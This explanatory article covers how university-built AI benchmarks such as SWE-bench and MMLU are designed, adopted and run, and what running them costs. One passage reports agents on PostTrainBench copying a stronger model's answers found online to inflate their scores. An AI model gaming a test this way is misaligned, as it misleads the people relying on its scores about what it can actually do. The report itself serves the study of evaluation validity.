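# How much academic benchmarks influence frontier AI development

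## What a benchmark is and why universities build them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Researchers have built them since the late 1950s, and AI companies now publish benchmark scores when they release a model. University groups built many of the best-known benchmarks, although universities now build few of the models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. The most capable of these come from frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the best current level.

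A benchmark is academic if university authors led its construction. Some researchers think such benchmarks can provide leverage, meaning influence over what a developer works on that is large relative to the money and computing power spent to gain it. Whether academics have that leverage depends partly on the resources a test requires and partly on how developers respond to it.

### The parts of a benchmark

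*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what scores can establish, lists four components of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric that turns a model's answers into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that number. An item is one question or task in the evaluation part, together with its correct answer or grading test. Benchmarks for current language models often have little or no training part because the models have already been trained on huge amounts of internet text.

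A single benchmark item is easy to score by hand. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) prints an example from COPA, a cause-and-effect task in its suite of eight English tests. The premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass," and the model must choose the cause from two alternatives: the sun was rising, or the grass was cut. The model earns one point for choosing the first, which is the correct answer, and nothing otherwise. The metric is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, so a model with 400 right answers on COPA's 500 test items scores 80%. Blind guessing would give about 50%.

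The overall score is then the average of the eight task scores, weighted equally. One COPA item is worth 0.2 percentage points on COPA and 0.025 points on the whole suite. Items in smaller tasks count for more. The pronoun task has 146 test items and the yes-or-no question task has 3,245, so one pronoun item moves the total about 22 times as much as one yes-or-no item. Wang and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently.

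A score on 500 items is also only an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate sound. First, the items must be independent of the model, a condition broken by contamination, which is the model's exposure during training to the items or their solutions. Second, the items must be random draws from the population of questions that the score is meant to cover. Third, there must be enough of them. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A model that gets half its answers right has a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 items and one point on 2,500, so a one-point gap between two models on COPA means very little. A separate problem is saturation, when leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes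 them.

### Why testing was affordable when training was not

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation anyone uses to run the finished model. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, compares the two per token (a word or a fragment of one). In training, each token needs a forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the model and takes about twice as much compute. Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about three times as much compute in training. Training a modern language model uses on the order of 10 trillion tokens.

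By comparison, one run of MMLU, a widely quoted benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, processes about 7 million tokens if each question and its short answer take 500 tokens. Training the same model takes as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, roughly four million times as much as the test. The full gap is larger, because the final training run is only the last step in development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists the earlier steps, including experiments at various scales and models that the company never releases.

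The costs of training and testing a model have also diverged. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of data from Epoch AI, shows the cost of the most expensive training run rising from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. Over the same years, inference became cheaper for any given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A university that could not afford to train a leading model could still afford to test one. Testing costs more when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning per question, or works through many steps in a software project, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

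### How shared tests came to organize research

The habit of testing rival systems on the same data took hold in speech recognition. By the mid-1980s, American funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because it had often fallen short of its promises. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how Charles Wayne, a program manager at the defense research agency DARPA, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech data in response. He then graded his program by performance on that data. One early dataset, TIMIT, held about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, split into fixed training and test sets. The language researcher Kenneth Church recalls in the chapter that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. *AI and the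 Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives equal credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM and notes that machine translation soon adopted the same approach.

Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) date the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had grown too large for its members to coordinate through personal contacts. Before then, they recall, the community was small, DARPA provided funding without requiring deliverables, and people judged demonstrations by watching them.

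DARPA could make its tests the norm because it paid for the research. A university group can't do this, so it has to offer a test that others want to use. An early success was a collection of datasets that David Aha, then a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, put online in 1987. Researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. Hardt and Recht point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that splitting data into training and test sets was already an old practice; the new idea was to reuse the same sets as benchmarks.

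ImageNet did this on a far larger scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs, which a mostly Stanford-based group of academics started in 2010. Entrants trained their systems on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label a second set and sent the answers to a server. The organizers kept the correct labels for the second set secret in nearly every year. The usual metric was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category was not among the system's five best guesses.

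The lowest error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a large neural network, a model with many layers of simple connected units, and reached 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2%. The following year 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep neural networks. Google won in 2014 with 6.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and that the classification contest ended that year.

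In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), which collects researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning without such benchmarks. The method carried a stigma, and it took striking results on a test that everyone understood to change minds. Nobody can test what would have happened without ImageNet, but the switch to deep learning among its entrants between 2012 and 2013 fits Wilson's account well.

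ImageNet showed which existing idea worked best. *Datasets* describes a similar case, the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ended in 2009. Matrix factorization had been published as a technique for film recommendation in 1998, although people often credit the contest with discovering it. The leaderboard provided clear evidence that the technique beat its rivals. Benchmark comparisons can also push a field in the wrong direction. In the 1990s another method, the support vector machine, performed about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks declined.

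*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) was language research's counterpart to ImageNet. It came from researchers at New York University and the University of Washington, with one coauthor at the company DeepMind. They wanted to move the field away from systems built for a single task, so they gathered nine existing English tasks, some with little training data, and ranked entrants by their average score. This design favored systems that could apply what they learned on one task to another. Entrants ran their own systems and uploaded the answers, so the hosts only had to score them.

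Company laboratories adopted GLUE at once. OpenAI and Google used it to test and showcase GPT and BERT, which scored 72.8 and 80.2. The best system without such pretraining had scored 63.7. By July 2019 the top score was 88.4, above the non-expert human score of 87.1. The original team, still led by universities but now including Facebook AI, had already announced SuperGLUE as the replacement. The team collected about 30 proposals through an open call and dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. GLUE clearly gave this work a common measure, but it is harder to say how much of the progress it caused, since Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the gains to ever larger models, more computation and more data, along with better designs.

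### The leverage argument

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside open *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety essay that dates from a 2022 draft, with the sentence "Metrics drive the ML field" (ML is machine learning). They argue that anyone who wants to influence the field or make a new subfield popular must therefore define its metrics. Hendrycks had done so as a contributor to MMLU and to MATH, another benchmark for language models.

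Hendrycks and Woodside's essay is mostly about why benchmarks fail. They treat a benchmark's success as the product of many factors, including ease of use, cost of evaluation, connection to a real problem and resistance to gaming, so one weak factor can make the benchmark fail. They also expect the most used benchmarks to attract still more use. They recommend that a test have at least a few thousand items, so that researchers can detect a gain of 1%. It should also yield a single number, start with low scores and need no human graders. They also advise benchmark developers to check which software packages industry laboratories ban.

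Moritz Hardt argues from history in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He says machine learning has advanced mainly through researchers competing for higher leaderboard scores, so anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. He also grants nearly everything that critics say about benchmarks: they narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and rely on badly paid annotators. He is especially sympathetic to the criticism that they serve industry and give large companies a structural advantage. In a talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) called benchmarks the keystone of the machine learning community.

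Hardt bases his explanation on how models rank against each other. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, every model's accuracy fell, by about five years' worth of progress according to *Datasets*, but the models that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one. Hardt reports the same stability on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. If rankings carry over in this way, a team that competes on one test also tends to build a model that is better elsewhere, which makes the competition worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Hardt does not extend this conclusion to current language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

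Hendrycks and Woodside wrote about researchers who choose what to work on. To get from there to frontier developers, the argument needs five premises:

1. **A benchmark is cheap to build and run.** Hendrycks and Woodside locate most of the difficulty in finding a good idea. They advise anyone who faces a bill of millions of dollars to spend more time searching the internet for usable data.
2. **Developers report it.** They publish its score when they release a model. Hardt notes that chief executives recite their MMLU numbers in presentations to shareholders.
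3. **Developers train toward what they report.** Hardt's example is the rivalry of companies over the dog breeds in ImageNet, which make up 118 of its 1,000 contest categories.
4. **Their priorities change as a result.** The developer puts effort into an ability that it would otherwise have neglected or reached later.
5. **The influence lasts and stays with the authors.** The academics who wrote the test continue to shape what developers try to improve.

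The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the first is false, academics may still have influence, but they don't get it cheaply. If the second is false, a developer has no public score to defend, and if the third is false, the score only measures what its models could do anyway. The third can hold without the fourth, since a developer might train hard for a test of something it already planned to build. If only the fifth is false, academics do influence the industry, but only until the test stops being useful or somebody else takes over writing it. Five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, would all be true only about a third of the time.

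## How a university group builds a benchmark

SWE-bench and MMLU, two of the best-known academic benchmarks, use questions taken from free, existing material. SWE-bench's questions come from programmers' working records, and MMLU's come mostly from practice exams. Each paper has seven authors, all at universities.

### SWE-bench: tasks from the history of software

In 2023 the standard programming test for language models was HumanEval, and most of its problems needed only a few lines of self-contained code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to be closer to a programmer's job, where fixing a bug can mean tracing a small error through a very large program. Six of the seven authors worked at Princeton and one at the University of Chicago.

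Their source was GitHub, a site where programmers keep the code of shared projects, each in its own repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature files an issue, a written description of the problem. A programmer with a solution submits proposed changes to the code as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful contributors also add tests, short programs that check whether the change works. So although nobody involved had a benchmark in mind, a merged pull request can supply a question (the issue), a reference answer (the change) and a grader (the tests).

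The team started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular repositories. A script kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It found the resolved issues by searching the pull request's text for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.

For the next filter, the team restored each candidate's project to its state before the fix, added the contributor's new tests and ran them. Then they applied the fix and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped candidates that would not install and those whose tests called a function introduced by the fix, since no one could guess that function's name from the issue. The final benchmark has 2,294 tasks, about one for every 41 pull requests. Django,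 a framework for building websites, accounts for 850 of them.

A model receives the issue, averaging 195 words, and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines, and must return a list of edits. The original programmers changed about 33 lines per task. The grader applies the model's edits and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It also runs a median of 51 regression tests, which check that the edits didn't break anything that worked before. A task is resolved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

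One task concerns Sphinx, a program that produces documentation for software. A user had reported that Sphinx ignored a setting when it formatted the "Other Parameters" section. SWE-Llama, a model the team had adapted for the benchmark, edited the right function but wrote it as if the setting were always on. The model got no credit because it failed a test that ran Sphinx with the setting off and compared the output with the correct text.

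No model at the time could read a whole codebase, so a search program chose which files to show each model by matching words in the issue. With those files, Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. When the team instead gave it the files the human programmer had edited, it solved 4.8%.

Building the benchmark mainly took an idea and the labor of getting old software to run. Each release of each project needs a particular version of Python, supporting libraries and an installation command, and the team worked these out by hand from the projects' documentation. A separate setup for each task would have reduced installation failures, but the team judged this too laborious and made one per release. They hired no crowdworkers. The benchmark itself required no training compute, although the team fine-tuned two small open models to compare with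 the commercial ones. Inference already strained their budget, so they ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks.

The method can also keep producing tasks newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench later did something similar with problems from programming contests. The method's main weakness is that contributors wrote their tests to check one particular fix. About 60% of the tasks have only one test that goes from failing to passing, and such a test may accept a bad solution or reject a good one. People checked the tests only later, for the subset called SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, three annotators reviewed each task, and 500 tasks remained.

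### MMLU: questions from existing exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and their colleagues at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois noticed that language models had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites, but were usually tested on grammar, reading comprehension and common sense. Models had also caught up with people on SuperGLUE within about a year, as they had on GLUE. The group proposed testing models on subjects that people have to study.

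Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free websites. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for admissions, and for the US medical licensing exam. Others came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. Most questions form the test set, and the rest are used as examples or to adjust settings.

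Every question has four options. The group chose this format because written answers are hard to grade and have no standard metric. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100. The answer is 76, and the wrong options include 75, which a student gets by subtracting and forgetting to add one. To score a model, the group showed it up to five solved examples and then the question. They took the letter the model rated most probable, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer, so grading needed no human judge.

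"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that experts would score about 89.8% on its test. The estimate uses the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where that was available and an educated guess elsewhere. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and blind guessing gives 25%. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. The best score at launch was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for answering questions.

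Building this benchmark mainly took student time. Exam writers and teachers had already supplied the expert knowledge, and OpenAI had paid to train GPT-3, which the group used through the company's paid interface. The only training the group did was to fine-tune a few small models for comparison. The idea was less original than SWE-bench's, since people have used exams to compare each other for centuries, but the timing was good. A year or two earlier, almost every model would have scored at chance, and researchers would have learned very little from the test.

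The free questions also contained errors. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes a later audit, MMLU-Redux, which rechecked 100 questions from each subject. The audit estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and it flagged 57% of the virology questions. Such errors can change which model looks best. Counting only the virology questions without errors moved Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from 16th place to first.

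### What makes developers adopt a test

*Successful language model evals*, by Jason Wei, offers a benchmark user's advice on how to build one. It compares tests that became widely used, including GLUE, MMLU and HumanEval, with some that did not. While at Google, Wei built MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later used.

The benchmarks that caught on report a single number. SWE-bench and MMLU, for example, each produce one percentage. Wei considers the first version of HELM, a Stanford project that measured models in many ways at once, a great effort with far too many metrics. A benchmark should also be easy to run. MMLU requires only a one-letter answer to each question. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, was one of Wei's favorites, but its parts needed different software and some took very long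 to run, which Wei thinks is why it was never widely adopted.

Researchers also have to trust the grader. Someone who concludes that a model lost a point for a correct answer may stop using the test altogether. Wei gave up on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, once GPT-4 was good enough that when it disagreed with the answer key, the key was usually wrong.

A test also needs enough items to give steady results, because developers run it repeatedly while a model is training. If the score varies too much from one saved version of the model to the next, they can't tell whether a change helped. Wei recommends at least 1,000 items, and perhaps more for a multiple-choice test. A later paper, *Signal and Noise*, supports the general point. It compares how well benchmarks separate better models from worse ones with how much scores vary between training steps, and finds that tests with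 a higher ratio of separation to variation are more reliable guides for decisions based on small experiments.

People must also care about the result. Wei once made a benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, which was cited about 40 times and found no following outside medical image analysis. By contrast, most people understand what it means to pass a professional exam or fix a broken program. A domain can also become popular later. Wei believes that interest in models for coding grew after products such as GitHub Copilot succeeded, so a benchmark's success may depend partly on luck with the market.

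Finally, a benchmark needs a prominent user. According to Wei, every successful test had a major paper that claimed a victory on it: BERT for GLUE, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla for MMLU, and OpenAI's Codex for HumanEval. Wei advises builders to offer to run the test on other people's models, and to win over managers, who can then ask their staff to use it. SWE-bench followed this pattern. *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, Latent Space's late 2025 interview with coauthor John Yang, describes the launch of Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition, as the turning point. SWE-bench got little attention when it came out in October 2023, but it became the industry standard after Devin's launch. Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks before the launch.

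Wei's account is persuasive about why researchers abandon a test, because it draws on Wei's own experience of doing so. It is less persuasive about what makes a test succeed, because most of its examples are famous tests, and many forgotten ones presumably also had a single-number score and an easy grader. MMLU became a favorite despite hundreds of faulty questions, so a test can evidently break one of Wei's rules if it does well enough on the others.

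### The dispute over low launch scores

Ofir Press, another of SWE-bench's authors, puts more weight on difficulty. In *State of Benchmarks*, Chen quotes Press's advice to imagine a test on which today's systems would score −200%. Press means that the questions should be so hard that models would still get zero if they became three times better. The *SWE-bench* paper requires both difficulty and answers that are easy to check. Programming suits both requirements, since a fix can take a person hours to write and a computer can test it in minutes. In the abstract of a talk for PyTorch, Press presents SWE-bench as evidence that academics on tight budgets can substantially influence the direction of research.

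A low score leaves room for improvement, and it may also attract people to the problem. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to a software test that fails today and shows the programmer what to work on. Konwinski's example was SWE-bench, on which the best entry in May 2024 scored 12.5% and the runner-up 3.8%. But a very low score can put people off at first. "People were afraid to even attempt it," Press recalls in Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent*. Press and colleagues responded by building their own system, SWE-agent, which let a model move through the code 100 lines at a time and warned it about careless editing mistakes.

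In the 2026 post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 thinks that builders are wrong to aim for the lowest possible scores at launch. If the test succeeds, developers will try to raise their scores by whatever method is easiest, and the test will in effect measure how well they apply that method. Builders should therefore ask in advance what would maximize the score. They can imagine a model that has trained on thousands of similar questions until it gets 90% right, and then ask what that model still couldn't do.

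One of shash42's examples is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours and a single processor to improve a small language model. Many people take it as a measure of whether AI can do AI research. The two best agents usually found a stronger model's answers online and trained the small model to imitate them. This works well on the test, but it can't advance the frontier, where there is no stronger model to imitate. Another example is MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images. A system can answer at least half of the questions correctly without seeing the images.

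The post also shows how a builder can produce an artificially low score. Suppose a frontier model answers 70% of a pool of questions correctly, and the builder keeps only the 30% it got wrong. The model then scores 0% on the finished test. If its mistakes were purely random, a different model of the same ability would be expected to score 70%, which would falsely suggest a large advance.

As shash42 acknowledges, mistakes are not purely random, but the effect occurs even when they are only partly random. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the pool, never solves 20%, and solves each of the remaining questions half of the time. It again gets 70% overall. Of the questions it fails, it can never solve two thirds and was unlucky on the other third. A second model with the same abilities would get half of that last third right, so it would score about 17% on the failed questions, compared with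 0% for the first. Filtering of this kind is common. Wolfe describes how the builders of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ran eight models on each question and removed the 5,886 that most of them answered correctly. Using eight models makes the result depend less on one model's bad luck, but it doesn't remove the problem.

This criticism does not apply to SWE-bench. The team filtered tasks by whether the human fix worked and did not remove any because a model had solved them, so Claude 2's 1.96% was a fair measure of how hard the tasks were for it. Press (2026) also uses the low starting scores to answer critics who say that SWE-bench is invalid because models have trained on its public answers. If the models had memorized the answers, Press says, they would not have started near 0%. This is a good argument about the models available at launch, but it doesn't show much about models trained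 after the benchmark became famous.

The best reply to shash42 is that the two goals are compatible, which shash42 largely accepts. shash42's post says that hard benchmarks are still useful as a direction for the field, and credits Press with recommending, in a less noticed part of the same guidelines, that builders think about how people will exploit a test. Removing shortcuts also keeps scores low for longer. A test needs room for scores to improve, but a low score by itself is poor evidence that the test is hard in the intended way, because faulty items can also lower scores. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder coding test, are broken.

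A benchmark can be useful even if models don't start near zero. The best score on MMLU was 48.9% at first, and the test stayed useful for several years. Reiter (2025), in *We need better LLM benchmarks*, found that many models scored close to 90% by January 2025, which may be the highest score possible given the errors in the answer key. Press's approach is still popular. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) features ProgramBench, a benchmark Yang also worked on, in which models must rebuild programs such as the database SQLite from scratch. Every frontier model scored 0% at launch, and a week later GPT-5.5 solved one task.

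Researchers can look for shortcuts in a benchmark without much work. They can train a small model on similar questions and see what it learns to exploit, or give the data to a coding agent and ask it to cheat. When shash42 tried the second method on an unfinished project, the agent found enough problems that the team rethought the whole evaluation.

### The quality of published benchmarks in 2024

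In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues checked how carefully researchers were building and maintaining benchmarks. The mostly Stanford-based group interviewed more than 20 people who make or use benchmarks and drew up 46 criteria, such as whether the builders involved experts in the subject, released working code and gave a contact address. At least two authors then scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 15 points for a criterion if the benchmark fully met it, 10 if it partly met it, 5 if its builders only mentioned it and 0 otherwise. The group considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

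Benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design and 10.1 for documentation, but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers the code and data others need to run the test. For 17 of the 24, the builders provided no easy way to reproduce the results in their own paper. For 14, they neither ran the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether a small gap between two models was real.

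MMLU came last when Reuel and colleagues scored benchmarks against 46 criteria, with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of science questions written by paid experts, got 11.0. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nevertheless all reported MMLU results when they introduced GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, and Anthropic had reported GPQA results beside them without mentioning the difference in quality. Developers evidently did not choose tests by these criteria. This is encouraging for a university group, which can win developers' attention without meeting all 46, but the companies may then be competing on a poor measurement.

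The ranking depends little on the quality of the questions. Reuel and colleagues weighted all criteria equally and left specialists in each subject to judge construct validity, which is how well a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark with excellent documentation and a bad answer key could rank well. MMLU's score of 5.5 is therefore a separate problem from the errors that the later audit found.

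Reuel and colleagues thought many of the faults were easy to fix. Adding comments to the code or naming a contact person takes little time. Repeating an evaluation to measure its uncertainty is more expensive, because every extra run of a model costs about as much as the first.

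## What it costs to run a benchmark on frontier models

After building a benchmark, a university group still has to run models on it, which can be very cheap for a multiple-choice test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a run of MMLU, at about 7 million tokens, would cost about $56 if the model answered each question with one letter. But current models usually reason at length before answering, and Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject experts, it paid about $2,200, more than for any earlier model.

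Agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps in an environment such as a website or a code repository, can cost several times as much to run, even with far fewer tasks.

### The bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports what such tests cost a university. The Princeton-led team surveyed 30 agentic benchmarks and chose nine, covering web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They ran nine models, from the expensive Claude Opus 4.1 to Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. On some benchmarks the team tried two scaffolds to see how much the choice mattered.

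The agents made 21,730 attempts at individual tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. Costs varied widely by model and benchmark. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. A full run of the cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, cost $13 on average, while a run of Online Mind2Web, in which agents do errands on websites, averaged over $450. The team didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project.

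The table shows the cost of a full run on five of the benchmarks. The medians and maximums come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). The minimums come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost analysis by the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation data.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Median run | Most expensive run |
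|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |

Ndzomga estimates that running a typical agent through the leaderboard's benchmarks costs about $800, so a university can afford to test one at the median prices. But people mostly want to know about the newest and strongest models, which are often near the top of the price range, and a single run of each is weak evidence of how well it performs.

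An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The Hugging Face analysis cites a TAU-bench result in which the success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Kapoor and colleagues generally ran each combination of model and scaffold once, since running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

Even then, some of the scores would be imprecise. A score near 50% on a 50-task test has a standard error of about 7 points. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the error from the agent's inconsistency, but reducing the error from having only 50 tasks requires adding tasks, which also costs money.

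Staff time adds to the cost. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team wrote shared software for the job. Running all the attempts one after another could take weeks, so the team spread them over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the time to hours. The team also paid for results it had to discard because a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench contained some of the test's own examples.

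### Why an agent costs more than a question

The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 each, compared with roughly 500 for an MMLU question. About 60 attempts use as many tokens as all of MMLU.

The number of steps accounts for most of these tokens. An agent fixing a bug reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and revises its work. Every step takes at least one call to the model (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *EarlyEval*), and a task can take dozens of steps. Each call normally includes a record of everything the agent has done so far. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record. After 50 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens because it reread the earlier steps on every call.

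Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, so that reading would cost $25.50 for one task. Developers lower the cost by storing text that the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. With Anthropic's discount, the same reading costs about $1.86. Neither figure includes the tokens that the agent writes.

The environment also takes time and computing power. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that it accounted for 34% of the evaluation time on WebArena, a test of web navigation, and 41% on tau2-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. In tau2-bench, a second model plays the customer, so the tester pays for two models.

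Grading can also be expensive. SWE-bench can use a project's own software tests, but many realistic tasks have no such tests. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, and a model grades its work against 8,316 criteria. The Hugging Face analysis puts the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, the attempts cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total. Grading by the smaller model o3-mini adds $1,320, and the rest pays for rented processors. Using o1 as the grader too would raise the cost of grading to about $16,600, twice that of the attempts. OpenAI also released a version that doesn't run the agent's code, because many groups could not afford the full benchmark.

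### Saving money by running fewer tasks

Testers can avoid nearly all of the cost of running a question set by using only a sample of the questions. According to the Hugging Face analysis, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for Stanford's HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Other researchers estimated MMLU scores with an error of about 2% from 100 of its 14,000 questions. A small share of the questions is enough to show the differences between models because many questions are redundant.

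Ndzomga proposed a similar shortcut for agents, which keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. In the statistical model behind the method, a task with pass rate *p* provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

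The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. The Hugging Face analysis gives the saving as 2 to 3.5 times. Ndzomga tried several ways of choosing tasks on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, and the best one still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Estimates of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable.

Agentic benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, since they start with dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and each remaining task still needs a full attempt. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another. Across the eight benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30.

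The savings vary more widely than Ndzomga's range suggests. *cua-speedrun* (2026) identified the smallest subsets of four computer-use tests that preserved the ranking of agents. These ranged from 50 of 295 tasks to 52 of 63, or from 5.9 times fewer tasks to 1.2 times fewer. Shi and colleagues shortened the attempts instead. In one of their examples, an agent made its only change to the program at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing it. They trained a predictor to stop an attempt once the outcome was clear, which eliminated 13% to 26% of the steps and shifted agents' scores by only one or two points on average.

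All these methods rely on records of earlier agents on the same benchmark, so somebody has to pay for full runs first. Ndzomga's filter also works poorly on new, hard tests. If models initially score near zero, as Press recommends, hardly any tasks have a pass rate between 30% and 70%. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such tasks out of 65.

### Falling prices and rising bills

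A tester who can't afford a model today could wait for the price to drop. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price at the time. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Many of Epoch AI's estimates of the decline are higher, partly because they track the price per token and leave out the extra tokens that newer models use. The evidence is reasonably good for science and mathematics questions, but the study had so few models for SWE-bench Verified that the data are compatible with no fall at all.

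Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen because better scores take more computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. At these rates, if running the leading model costs $1,000 today, the same score will cost $100 to $200 in a year, but running the new leading model will cost $3,000 to $18,000.

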